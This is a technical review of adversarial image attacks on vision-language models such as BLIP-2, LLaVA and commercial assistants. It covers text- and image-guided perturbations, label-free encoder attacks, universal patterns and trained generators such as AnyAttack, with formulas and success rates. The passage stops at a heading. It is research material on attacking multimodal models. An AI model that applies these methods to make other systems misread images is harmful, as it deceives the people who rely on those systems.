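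The choice of guidance matters much less when any wrong description counts as success. Wang and colleagues also counted how often the victim model stopped describing the source image correctly, whether or not it described the target. On UniDiffuser, this happened for 91.1% of images with text guidance and 98.0% with image guidance. On BLIP-2, the figures were 93.5% and 97.8%, while targeted success was 70.6% with text guidance and 82.8% with image guidance.

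### What a target image gets wrong

A generated picture of "a lamb eating from a trough" has to show a particular lamb, in a particular light, with some background behind it. The attack reproduces as much of this as it can in the embedding, because it has no information about which parts matter to the attacker. Wang and colleagues write that one image may capture only one appearance of the target concept.

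A target image can also fail to convey something that the target text states. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the target was a hand-drawn sketch of a Porsche 911. BLIP-2 described the altered image as a pencil drawing of a small sports car, which matches the sketch's style and subject but omits the make. When the target was a photo of a mushroom growing from the earth, BLIP-2 described a stuffed white mushroom next to some leaves. Both results would satisfy an attacker who wanted a general change of subject, but the first would not satisfy one who needed the words "Porsche 911".

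Text has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out everything the attacker didn't mention. In *Replace-then-Perturb*, Jang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a picture of an apple among books, alphabet blocks and pencils. The attacker wants the model to identify a baseball in place of the apple. If the attack moves the embedding towards the text "a baseball", the model's output mentions a baseball, but its answers to questions about the rest of the scene, such as what is below the ball, are unnatural. A picture of a baseball generated from the same text would have much the same problem, since it wouldn't contain the books or the blocks either.

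Jang and colleagues solve this by editing the source image to make the target image. A segmentation model, which marks the part of a picture that matches a text, finds the apple. An inpainting model then paints a baseball in its place. The edited picture differs from the source image only where the attacker wants a change, so matching it should not affect how the model interprets the books and blocks. In another example, a stop sign becomes a 50 mph speed limit sign in the same street.

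Jang and colleagues also changed which embeddings the attack compares. AttackVLM uses a single embedding that summarises the whole image, while they use the separate patch embeddings, which preserve more information about where things are and which models such as LLaVA use to generate their answers.

### Several images or several layers

Instead of editing one target image, an attacker can use many and hope that their accidental details cancel out. Wang and colleagues generate a pool of pictures from the target sentence and keep the five that the surrogate rates as most similar to it. The attack then maximises a weighted average of the similarities to all five:

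$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{k=1}^{5} a_k \cos\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x_k)\big), \qquad a_k = \frac{e^{s_k/5}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{s_j/5}}$$

Here $x_k$ is one of the five pictures, $s_k$ is its similarity to the target sentence and $a_k$ is its weight. The weights are meant to favour the most relevant pictures, but this formula makes them nearly equal. A picture with a similarity of 0.34 gets a weight only about 1% larger than one with 0.28, so the result is close to a plain average.

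Adding these five pictures to text guidance raised targeted success from 48.2% to 83.2% on UniDiffuser and from 27.6% to 66.1% on LLaVA. On BLIP-2, success rose from 70.6% to 83.3%, hardly more than the 82.8% that a single target image achieved without text. The combined attack also beat a single image on UniDiffuser, but this doesn't show that five pictures are better than one, because the combined attack also uses text.

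Wang and colleagues varied the number of pictures on UniDiffuser. With one picture, the similarity between the model's answers and the target sentences was 0.742, above the 0.697 of AttackVLM's image guidance. The similarity peaked at five pictures and fell slightly with more, which they attribute to the extra pictures being less relevant.

Wang and colleagues also compared embeddings at several layers of the encoder instead of only at the end. A deep encoder starts with simple patterns and reaches recognisable content in its later layers, so an attack that controls only the final embedding doesn't constrain the earlier layers. They picked three layers from the second half of the network and compared the altered picture with the target at each one, using pictures, text or both.

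The text-only version of the attack matched the picture's intermediate embeddings to the sentence's, which was possible because the surrogate's text encoder has layers of its own. It succeeded on 78.2% of images on UniDiffuser and 83.3% on BLIP-2, compared with 72.1% and 82.8% for image guidance at the final layer. Much of text's disadvantage in 2023 therefore came from using it only at the final layer.

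The same idea helps image guidance. Adding the five pictures' intermediate embeddings to ordinary text guidance gave 84.9% on UniDiffuser and 92.3% on BLIP-2. With all parts combined, the attack reached 89.4% and 94.7%.

### Text guidance at the connecting layer

An attacker's surrogate can include the connecting layer as well as the image encoder. In BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 this layer is a Q-Former, which turns a picture into 32 embeddings that each draw on different aspects of it. Developers train a Q-Former in two stages, first on pairs of images and texts, then with a particular language model attached. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks* uses a copy from the end of the first stage, when the Q-Former has learned to relate pictures to text but isn't yet specialised for one language model.

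The attack changes the picture, without using a target image, so that the Q-Former responds as if the target sentence described it. The first of its three losses moves the closest of the 32 embeddings even closer to the sentence. The second raises the probability that the Q-Former's text component would generate the sentence from the picture. The third uses a small classifier that predicts whether a picture and a text belong together. All three also push the picture away from a caption of the source image, and the attack adds ordinary text guidance at the encoder.

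The table shows how often GPT-4 judged that the victim's answer matched the target sentence. The first two columns give results for AttackVLM's two attacks, rerun with the victim's own image encoder.

| Victim | Text at the encoder | Image at the encoder | Text at the connecting layer and encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 60.8% | 69.3% | 87.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 59.9% | 66.3% | 75.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 59.9% | 72.6% | 87.2% |
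| LLaVA | 37.6% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 28.7% | 34.2% | 40.4% |

Text guidance at the connecting layer did better than image guidance at the encoder on every victim. It led by 9 to 18 points on the three models with a Q-Former, but by only 5 to 6 points on LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, which use simpler connecting layers. Part of the advantage on the first three may therefore come from a surrogate that resembles them more closely. The connecting-layer attack also pushes away from the source image's caption, which neither of AttackVLM's attacks does, and this may explain part of the advantage too.

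Text has a clearer advantage when the attacker wants to change only one detail. The same paper tested this on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. For each of 1,065 cases, GPT-4o wrote a false answer to one question, and the attack tried to make the victim give that answer. The paper used a second question, about an unrelated part of the picture, to check whether the attack had changed anything else. At the encoder, text guidance produced the false answer more often than image guidance on all five victims, by 6 points on BLIP-2 and between 1 and 2 points on the others. This is to be expected when the target is a short answer, such as the colour of someone's coat, because an image generator has to invent the rest of the scene.

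Attacks on the encoder also made many unrelated answers wrong, whether text or an image guided them. On BLIP-2, text guidance produced the false answer in 70.2% of cases, and the model still answered 70.3% of the unrelated questions correctly. With image guidance, the figures were 64.0% and 72.5%. BLIP-2 had answered every question correctly before the attack, so both kinds of guidance made more than a quarter of the unrelated answers wrong.

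The connecting layer allows finer control because the attacker can treat its 32 embeddings differently. One version of the attack picks the three most similar to the target answer and keeps the other 29 close to their original values. On BLIP-2, this produced the false answer in 83.3% of cases and preserved 85.2% of the unrelated answers. This version serves the same purpose as Jang and colleagues' edited target image without needing such an image, but the paper doesn't compare the two methods.

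### Text and images together

Zhao and colleagues' ranking of image guidance above text guidance has held up for the case they tested, in which the attack matches one embedding from the end of the encoder to either a sentence or a picture. Both later papers found the same order when the attacker wanted to replace the whole content of the image. But text guidance equalled or beat AttackVLM's image guidance when it was applied at several layers or at the connecting layer, and for changes to a single detail it did better even at the encoder. Recent attacks often use both kinds of guidance.

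Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, tested how much of each to use. Their method, MPCAttack, starts with a target image and has a vision-language model write a description of it. It then blends the CLIP embeddings of the picture and the description into a single target:

$$z_t = \lambda\, E(x_t) + (1-\lambda)\, w_t$$

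If λ is 1, the target comes only from the picture, and if λ is 0, only from the description. The attack transferred best to open models at an intermediate value, and Li and colleagues chose 0.6. They report that too much weight on the description made the attack miss fine visual detail, while using the picture alone made it less consistent in meaning.

Adding the description improves on the target image alone, even though the description contains nothing that the image doesn't. A description such as "a lamb at a trough" names the lamb and the trough but not the shade of the grass, so it may indicate which features of the image the attack should prioritize. This would help with the image's unwanted background and style.

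However, the experiment can't show how well text would work by itself. MPCAttack uses two image encoders besides CLIP, and these compare pictures with pictures whatever the value of λ, so much of the guidance would come from the target image even with λ at 0.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes O-Attack, which also combines a target image with text, using several GPT-written captions of that image. Nie and colleagues first looked for the layers at which CLIP's image and text encoders agree. They ran 1,000 captioned photographs through the encoders and compared, layer by layer, which photographs the image encoder represented similarly and which captions the text encoder represented similarly. The encoders agreed across a block of late layers, and some pairs of layers before the last agreed at least as well as the final pair.

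The same was true between surrogates and victims. The image encoders of CLIP and the open model InternVL-3.5, for example, resembled each other more at some earlier layers in this block than at the last one. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that text guidance was much more effective when applied at several layers. Nie and colleagues therefore match the altered picture to the target image and its captions throughout the late layers. They leave out the early layers, where images and texts don't yet correspond and a caption would only add noise.

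## What can an attack do with the source image alone?

An attacker who has no label, caption or target image can still push the altered picture's embedding away from that of the source image. In the notation used earlier, the attack solves:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x)\big)$$

The attack itself is label-free, although the encoder may have learned from captions, as CLIP did.

This attack can't start from the unaltered picture. The distance there is zero, which is its lowest possible value, so it has no slope in any direction. For the squared distance, the gradient is:

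$$\nabla_\delta \lVert E(x+\delta)-E(x)\rVert^2 = 2\,J^{\top}\big(E(x+\delta)-E(x)\big)$$

The matrix $J$ holds the rate at which each number in the embedding changes with each pixel value. If $\delta$ is zero, the difference in brackets is zero, so the whole gradient is zero and its sign gives PGD no direction to step in.

Suppose the embedding is a single number that rises by 0.5 when a certain pixel brightens by one level. Brightening the pixel by $\delta$ levels gives a squared distance of $0.25\delta^2$, whose gradient is $0.5\delta$. This is zero at the start, so the pixel doesn't change. If the pixel instead starts 0.001 levels brighter, the gradient is 0.0005, and PGD takes a full step upwards because it uses only the gradient's sign; if it starts 0.001 levels darker, the step is downwards. Zini and colleagues therefore add random noise before the first step, typically about a millionth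 of the pixel range, or 1/4,000 of one brightness level.

### Pushing against the model's own prediction

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, used a label-free attack to train classifiers when most of the pictures have no labels. For each picture, they look for the small change that most alters the model's own predicted probabilities, then train the model to keep its prediction steady under that change. The training still uses labels where they exist, but the attack never does. It solves:

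$$\max_{r}\; \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x+r)}$$

The sum measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The perturbation is called $r$ here because the limit is on its overall length rather than on each pixel.

The husky image from before has probabilities of 0.70 for "husky", 0.25 for "malamute" and 0.05 for "cat". An attack on the label "husky" pushed the three scores by (−0.30, +0.25, +0.05). In the label-free attack, the push on each score is its label's new probability minus the old one, so at the start it is (0, 0, 0). If random noise lowers "husky" to 0.69 and raises "malamute" to 0.26, the push becomes (−0.01, +0.01, 0) and the attack continues towards "malamute". But the noise might equally raise "husky" to 0.71 and lower "malamute" to 0.24. The attack would then keep raising the probability of "husky", moving the probabilities far from their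 starting values while leaving the model's answer correct.

In a longer paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), Miyato, Maeda and colleagues explained why a random start leads to more than random noise. For a small change $r$ to the picture, the sum is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}r^{\top}Hr$, where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the sum curves in each direction. The best small change lies along the direction of greatest curvature. Taking the gradient at a tiny random offset multiplies that offset by $H$, which stretches it most in this direction. For example, if there are only two directions, with curvatures 10 and 1, an offset of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (6, 0.8), or (0.99, 0.13) after rescaling to length 1. Repeating the step brings the offset closer to the direction of greatest curvature, but a single gradient was enough in their experiments. The approximation has the same value for $r$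 and $-r$, so the random offset determines which of the two opposite directions the attack takes.

The directions found this way were much more useful for training than random ones. With 100 labelled digits and many unlabelled ones, virtual adversarial training gave a test error of 1.36%, compared with 6.81% for random perturbations. On small colour photographs with 4,000 labels, the errors were 14.9% and 18.6% respectively. These are errors on unaltered pictures, so they don't measure how often the attack makes a model err.

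### Attacks on encoders trained without labels

Virtual adversarial training needs a classifier whose predictions it can disturb. In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) attacked contrastive encoders, which are trained without labels. Each picture is randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured to make two versions, and the encoder is trained to give these similar embeddings while keeping other pictures' embeddings apart.

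The attack alters one version so that the encoder has trouble matching it with the other. With $z$ for the embedding of the altered version, $z'$ for that of the other version, $z_j$ for those of other pictures and $\tau$ for a scaling constant, it solves:

$$\max_{\delta}\; -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(z,z')/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(z,z')/\tau}+\sum_{j} e^{\text{sim}(z,z_j)/\tau}}$$

Neither the encoder's training nor the attack uses labels, but the attack uses other pictures as well as the source image. These act much like the wrong labels in cross-entropy, and the altered picture moves towards the ones it already resembles. The gradient is also no longer zero, because the two versions differ from the start. *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, a 2022 survey, describes a simpler variant that pairs a picture only with its own altered copy.

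The other pictures may not matter much. Kim and colleagues trained several networks, each on examples from a different version of the attack, and then tested them against a standard label-guided attack at 8/255. The network trained with the formula above kept 40.3% accuracy, and the one trained with plain squared distance kept 40.1%. The one trained with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two embeddings, kept 9.3%.

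They also computed label-free and label-guided examples on the same network and tested both on a second network, which was 81.6% accurate on unaltered pictures. At a budget of 8/255, the label-guided examples lowered its accuracy to 69.8% and the label-free ones to 47.3%. Doubling the budget lowered accuracy under the label-guided attack to 49.0% but barely changed it under the label-free attack, where it was 47.4%. The label-free method works on cropped and recoloured copies, so if the test used such copies, the edits themselves may have caused many of the errors and much of the label-free attack's advantage at 8/255.

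### One altered picture, several tasks

In a vision-language model, the language model's answers depend on the encoder's output whatever the user asks. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, exploit this by attacking only the encoder, without using a caption, a question or a label. They lower the cosine similarity between the patch embeddings of the altered picture and those of the original. These are their results for the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 4/255, next to those of an attack on the single embedding that summarises the picture:

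| Task | Unaltered picture | Attack on the summary embedding | Attack on the patch embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO, CIDEr score) | 115.5 | 25.8 | 7.1 |
| Questions about text in pictures (TextVQA, accuracy) | 37.1% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| General questions (VQAv2, accuracy) | 74.5% | 49.7% | 38.4% |
| Whether an object is present (POPE, F1 score) | 84.5 | 61.6 | 42.8 |

The attack hurt performance least on the general questions, probably because a model can guess many of the answers from the question alone. Mei and colleagues found some support for this in the model's attention, which was slightly weaker on the image and stronger on the instruction when it answered questions than when it wrote captions. The POPE score of 42.8 suggests that the model often missed objects that were there, although Mei and colleagues take it as a sign that the attack makes models invent objects.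 POPE has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 67.

The patch embeddings are the better target, because LLaVA generates its answers from them. Mei and colleagues estimate that an attack on the summary moves the patch embeddings by at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ times as much as it moves the summary, where $n$ is the number of patches. With 256 patches, that is less than a fifth. Their derivation assumes that the encoder attends roughly equally to all patches, but the table's results are consistent with the estimate. They also prove that a purely linear connecting layer can't cancel a change in the patch embeddings, and they measured that LLaVA's connecting layer would pass on at least 0.6 times the size of the change. However, the proof doesn't strictly apply to LLaVA's layer, which is a two-layer network.

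Cosine similarity was the best loss in these experiments, although it had been the worst in Kim and colleagues' training test. At 2/255, it lowered the caption score to 10.8, compared with 46.9 for straight-line distance. Mei and colleagues suggest that straight-line distance concentrates the change in a few of the embedding's numbers, and that the connecting layer may not respond to those. However, Zini and colleagues used squared distance with a larger budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, and changed the meaning of at least 93% of the descriptions on each of their four models.

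Attacking only the encoder also takes much less computation. On Qwen2.5-VL, Zini and colleagues produced an adversarial example in about 100 seconds, whereas an attack through the full model had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes.

### What a correct caption adds

Mei and colleagues also used correct captions or answers to guide white-box attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives the results for each kind of guidance on three tasks, again at 4/255. OK-VQA is a set of questions that require outside knowledge.

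| Guidance | Caption score (COCO) | Accuracy on VQAv2 | Accuracy on OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5% | 58.9% |
| Correct captions | 13.1 | 45.9% | 25.7% |
| Correct VQAv2 answers | 58.5 | 25.3% | 41.7% |
| Correct OK-VQA answers | 43.8 | 53.3% | 14.6% |
| Source image alone | 7.1 | 38.4% | 21.9% |

A correct answer clearly helps an attack on the questions it belongs to, but a correct caption made this attack no stronger, even on captioning. This makes sense because an attack on one correct caption can leave others probable, while moving all the patch embeddings disturbs the information the model needs to produce any of them. In every case, using the source image alone also did more damage than using guidance from a different task.

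However, a stronger series of guided attacks reduced the caption score to 3.1 and accuracy on TextVQA to zero, so an attacker with the correct answers can find errors that the label-free attack misses. The series took 42 hours on the full caption test, while the label-free attack took 8.5. All the guided attacks also used gradients from the whole model, so neither comparison shows how much the caption or answer helped on its own.

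Zheng and colleagues' experiments on CLIP itself come closer to doing so, and there the class names made the attack far stronger. But CLIP also classified the picture by comparing it with those names, so the guided attack worked directly on the quantity that determined success. A free-text description doesn't depend on a single comparison of this kind.

An attack can also use a caption to find which parts of the picture matter. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has another model write a short caption and uses CLIP to find the patches that match it. Hiding those patches removed more of the important words from a model's description than hiding random patches did. The attack still pushes the embedding away from its starting point, but also away from the caption, and it allows larger changes in the matching patches.

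These examples, computed on one CLIP encoder, succeeded on 55.4% of images on LLaVA, 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% on InternVL3. The best earlier attack in their comparison was 8 to 10 points behind. The caption can't explain the whole lead, because that earlier attack also uses text, according to Mei and colleagues. Also, in Zhang and colleagues' formula, the budget of 8/255 is an average over the picture. If the matching patches filled a quarter of the picture evenly, each pixel there could change by up to 27/255.

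### Encoders the attacker doesn't have

Adversarial examples made without labels sometimes do little harm to a model with a different encoder. Mei and colleagues computed some on ordinary CLIP at 8/255 and tried them on a LLaVA model that used the encoder from *Robust CLIP*, which was adversarially trained without labels. The caption score fell only from 102.4 to 100.4. Examples computed on the robust encoder lowered the ordinary LLaVA's score from 115.5 to 38.7. Mei and colleagues think that a robust encoder ignores superficial patterns, so an attack on it has to disturb features that other encoders also use.

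### One pattern for many pictures

Each attack so far was made for a single picture. A universal perturbation is one pattern that can be added to many pictures to disturb them, including pictures not used to make it. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how to make one from a vision encoder without text or gradients from the language model.

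Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, wanted a pattern that would also work on unfamiliar encoders. They start from random noise and minimise the average similarity between each picture's embeddings with and without the pattern:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\text{sim}\big(E_i(x+\delta),\,E_i(x)\big)\Big]$$

The average is over ImageNet images $x$ and $k$ surrogate CLIP encoders $E_i$. The untargeted attack uses no ImageNet labels or text. A separate targeted version replaces the second embedding with the embedding of a chosen text and maximises the similarity.

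The surrogates come from a pool of 16, 32 or 64 encoders, of which each step uses a quarter. To pick them, X-Transfer gives every encoder a score:

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

$R_i$ is a running average of the similarity that remains on encoder $i$, so it is high if the pattern doesn't yet fool that encoder. $n_i$ is the number of times the method has picked encoder $i$, and $n$ is the total number of picks. After 1,000 picks, an encoder with a similarity of 0.6 and 100 picks scores 0.97, while one with a similarity of 0.5 but only 25 picks scores 1.24, so the method picks the second one first. The rule favours encoders that are hard to fool but still returns to those it has rarely picked.

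Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on nine CLIP encoders outside the pool, with a budget of 12/255. They measured success as the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroyed. The average over eight classification datasets was 48.4% with a single surrogate and 69.2%, 73.6% and 75.6% with the three pools. The size of the pool matters more than the scoring rule, since picking encoders at random from the pool of 16 still gave 66.9%. Using one encoder at each step worked about as well as using all 16 and took 0.3 days of GPU time instead of 8.

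The same patterns also harmed vision-language models, to very different degrees. The pattern from the largest pool reduced caption scores on COCO by 64% for BLIP-2, 53% for OpenFlamingo, 30% for LLaVA and 29% for MiniGPT-4. Mei and colleagues' attack reduced LLaVA's score by 94% with a third of the budget, but it computed a new perturbation for every picture and had access to LLaVA's encoder.

### No choice of error

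An attack with only the source image can move away from it but has no information about where to go. In the three-number embedding used earlier, a photograph of a husky was at (1, 0, 0) and one of a coconut at (0, 1, 0), so their similarity is 0. The point (−1, 0, 0) has a similarity of −1 to the husky, so it meets the attack's goal better than the coconut does, even if no real picture has that embedding. Among points that are equally far away, the random start and the shape of the network determine where the picture ends up.

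Many of Huang and colleagues' universal patterns, for example, look to people like buildings with bits of meaningless writing, but CLIP associates them with unrelated things such as cheese. The attack did not specify either result.

An attacker could run the attack from many random starts and keep a result that suits him, but he may never get the answer he needs. To steer the attack towards that answer, he has to add something the source image doesn't supply. X-Transfer's targeted version adds a text, and AnyAttack adds a target image.

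## Can an attack be trained without labels or chosen targets?

Most of the attacks so far start afresh with every picture. PGD takes tens or hundreds of steps on one source image and keeps nothing that would help with the next. An attacker can instead train a network, called a generator, that makes the change in a single pass. With $t$ for the output the attacker wants, the two approaches solve:

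$$\text{per image:}\quad \min_{\delta} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big) \qquad\qquad \text{generator:}\quad \min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(G_\theta(x_i)),\, t\big)$$

Here $G_\theta(x_i)$ is the generator's altered version of picture $x_i$, clipped to the perturbation budget. Training adjusts the generator's weights $\theta$ over $N$ pictures instead of adjusting the pixels of one. After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate's gradients. A universal perturbation is also computed in advance, but it adds the same pattern to every picture, while this generator can adapt the change to each one.

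### Matching photographs of the target class

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, trained generators to move any photograph into a chosen ImageNet class. Earlier generators had learned to do this from cross-entropy on the target label. Naseer and colleagues used 1,300 photographs of the target class instead, and trained the generator until the surrogate responded to an altered picture much as it did to those photographs. If $p$ is the surrogate's output for an altered picture and $q$ its output for a target photograph, both converted into probabilities, the main part of the loss is:

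$$\sum_j (p_j - q_j)\,\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The matching loss is zero only if the two outputs are identical. Suppose the surrogate gives a real photograph of a fire truck a probability of 0.80 for "fire truck", 0.15 for "tow truck" and 0.05 for "ambulance", and gives an altered picture 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Cross-entropy on the label "fire truck" is 0.22 for the real photograph and 0.02 for the altered picture, so it rewards the attack for making the surrogate more confident than it is about the real photograph. The matching loss for the altered picture is 0.48, and 0.38 of that comes from "tow truck", whose probability is now too low. Of two further terms, one applies the same matching to rotated, cropped and recoloured copies, and the other makes the similarities among altered pictures resemble those among the target photographs.

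Naseer and colleagues expected this to help with transfer because the boundaries between classes differ from one network to another. They computed adversarial pictures on a surrogate classifier, VGG-19, and tested them on a victim, DenseNet-121, with a budget of 16/255 and ten target classes. PGD's pictures reached the target class 95.7% of the time on the surrogate but only 0.3% on the victim. An earlier generator trained with cross-entropy reached 98.2% on the surrogate and 16.2% on the victim, and the new one reached 98.5% and 45.8%. Training a generator therefore helped a great deal even with the old loss. One likely reason is that the same weights have to work for 50,000 training pictures, so the generator can't rely on quirks in the surrogate's response to any one of them. The content of the training pictures hardly matters, since a generator trained on paintings did almost as well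 on photographs, with 45.5%.

The paper describes the method as independent of labels, and the loss contains none, but someone still has to collect pictures of the target class, such as 1,300 pictures of fire trucks. Naseer and colleagues took theirs from ImageNet's training set and then discarded the labels. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) describes the target pictures as ones whose true label is the target class. When the surrogate is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the method also matches its 1,000 class scores, which the classifier learned from labels. With an encoder trained on unlabelled pictures as the surrogate, the method still outperformed the earlier generators, which needed a labelled classifier. In that case, class information enters only through the choice of target photographs.

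A more practical limit is that each generator learns only one target. Naseer and colleagues trained ten generators to cover ten classes and a hundred to cover a hundred. That is manageable for a classifier with a fixed list of classes, but not for a vision-language model, whose descriptions aren't limited to a list.

### One decoder for any target

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, removed this limit by making the target an input. Their generator is a decoder, a network that turns an embedding back into something the size of a picture. CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder, whose weights stay fixed, first reduces a picture $x$ to 512 numbers. The decoder $F$ turns these into noise within a budget of 16/255. Added to an unrelated picture $x_r$, the noise should make the encoder produce the embedding of $x$:

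$$E\big(x_r + F(E(x))\big) \approx E(x)$$

AnyAttack's decoder does not take $x_r$ as input, so its noise for a given target is the same whatever image it is added to. Each output is in effect a universal perturbation for that target. Naseer's generator works the opposite way, taking the source image as input, with its target built into the weights.

This may also make the noise easier to see, because the decoder can't place it where the source image would hide it. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which presents a per-image attack called M-Attack, describes AnyAttack's changes as template-like and easy to notice. By its measurements, AnyAttack changes pixel values by an average of about three quarters of the budget, compared with about half for M-Attack.

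### A batch of three

To train the decoder, Zhang and colleagues take a batch of pictures and use each one twice, as a target and as something to put noise on. Suppose the batch contains a husky, a coconut and an ambulance. The decoder makes one noise pattern from each, and the method then shuffles the pictures and adds the patterns to them:

| Noise made from | Added to, in one shuffle | Added to, in another |
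|---|---|---|
| Husky | Coconut | Ambulance |
| Coconut | Ambulance | Husky |
| Ambulance | Husky | Coconut |

The real batches held 600 pictures per processor and used five shuffles, so each pattern had to work on several source images, but the decoder generated it only once. On average, a random shuffle leaves one picture in its original place, which hardly matters in a batch of 600.

The loss is contrastive, like the one Kim and colleagues used to attack encoders. With $z_i$ for the embedding of picture $i$, $a_i$ for that of the picture carrying the noise made from it, and $\tau$ for a scaling constant called the temperature, training solves:

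$$\min_{\theta}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot a_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{z_i\cdot a_j/\tau}}$$

For each target, the formula compares the $n$ altered pictures with it, and the loss is low if the most similar picture is the one carrying that target's noise.

Take the husky in the first shuffle, early in training. Its embedding might have a similarity of 0.6 to the coconut carrying husky noise, 0.3 to the ambulance carrying coconut noise, and 0.7 to the husky carrying ambulance noise, because that picture still looks like a husky to the encoder. With a temperature of 1, the right picture gets a share of:

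$$\frac{e^{0.6}}{e^{0.6}+e^{0.3}+e^{0.7}} = 0.35$$

The husky's part of the loss is −log 0.35, or 1.05. The decoder can lower it mainly by making the husky noise more convincing on the coconut or by making the ambulance noise hide the husky underneath. Because of the shuffling, every source image is also some other pattern's target, so the loss penalises whatever remains of it, although no term in the formula is specifically for removing the source.

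A lower temperature concentrates the loss more on the worst confusion. At 1, the pushes on the three similarities are in the proportion +0.65, −0.26 and −0.39. At 0.07, they are +0.81, almost zero and −0.80, so the harmless ambulance picture has almost no effect and nearly all the downward push is on the picture that still looks like a husky. Zhang and colleagues lower the temperature from 1 to 0.07 over the first 10,000 of 520,000 steps. If the similarities become 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, the husky's part of the loss at 0.07 is about 0.001.

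The pictures for this stage came from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, but the training did not use the captions. A second stage adapts the decoder to a smaller collection such as MS-COCO. For tasks that match pictures with captions, this stage keeps a contrastive loss but applies it in both directions, so that each altered picture must also be more similar to its own target than to the others. For other tasks, it only maximises the similarity between each altered picture and its target. The strongest version also adds two auxiliary encoders as surrogates in this second stage. Decoders trained without the first stage did much worse.

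### Who supplies the target?

Zhang and colleagues call their method both self-supervised and unsupervised, and contrast it with attacks that need a target label or a target image. They write the objective of an ordinary image-guided attack and their own as follows:

$$\min\, L\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_t)\big) \qquad\qquad \min\, L\big(f(x_r+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

The two are the same apart from the names. In the second, $x_r$ is the source image and $x$ is the target image, although the paper calls $x$ the original image and describes it as the supervision. Because "original" suggests the image under attack, a reader could easily mistake AnyAttack for a method that needs only a source image, like those in the previous section.

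The main difference is that nobody chooses the targets during training, because each picture in the batch serves as one in turn. Someone using the finished decoder, as the VisInject study later did, has no batch to draw from and must supply a picture of what the victim model's output should describe. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, the targets came from MS-COCO and the source images from ImageNet.

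| Attack | Chosen before training | Labels in the loss | Needed for each attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD towards a target image | (No training stage) | None | Source image and target image |
| Naseer and colleagues | A target class and photographs of it | None | Source image |
| AnyAttack | Nothing | None | Source image and target image |

Only the decoder is trained without labels. CLIP learned from captions, so the embeddings that the decoder learns to imitate reflect what people wrote about pictures. The two auxiliary encoders were trained on ImageNet, most likely with its class labels. The embedding of a target image may therefore provide more guidance than one from an encoder trained on pictures alone, but the experiments don't include such an encoder for comparison.

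### How well it worked at first

The main test was retrieval on MS-COCO. A search with an altered picture should return the captions of its target image, and a search with those captions should return the altered picture. Zhang and colleagues averaged six success rates, which measured how often a match came first, in the top five and in the top ten in each direction. On CLIP ViT-B/16, a model related to the surrogate, AnyAttack averaged 35.9%, while AttackVLM's two attacks averaged about 1%. For AnyAttack, a caption of the target came first for 14.8% of the altered pictures and appeared in the top ten for 48.0%.

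AttackVLM was a weak baseline. The best per-image attack in the comparison, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from work on classifiers, averaged 20.9%. AnyAttack averaged 26.2% without the auxiliary encoders, so its lead over that attack was about 5 points, compared with 15 when it used them. On the larger ViT-L/14, the lead without them was 2 points. On a task where a model judges whether a sentence fits a picture, AnyAttack succeeded 44.8% of the time with the auxiliary encoders but 17.5% without them, below the 24.8% of the best per-image attack. Much of AnyAttack's advantage therefore comes from using these encoders as extra surrogates, and a per-image attack can use several surrogates too.

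AnyAttack's results were much weaker when open models had to write descriptions. InstructBLIP's captions for the altered images scored 20.3 on CIDEr against the target images' captions, and three other models scored between 5.3 and 13.3, far below what good captions get. When AttackVLM altered the images, InstructBLIP's captions scored about 3.4, close to the 3.0 that Schlarmann and Hein measured for captions assigned at random. AnyAttack therefore conveyed something about the target, but seldom enough for an accurate description.

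For commercial models, Zhang and colleagues used 100 target images and a different kind of question. They showed the model an altered picture with a text and asked whether the text was highly relevant, partially relevant or not relevant, counting either of the first two answers as a success. By this rule, AnyAttack succeeded on 38% of pictures with GPT-4o mini and 31% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. This test is easier to pass than one that asks for a description, because the model only has to recognise a trace of something already named. But AttackVLM scored only 0 to 2% under the same rule, so the models weren't simply calling unrelated texts partially relevant.

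### Why later tests found so little

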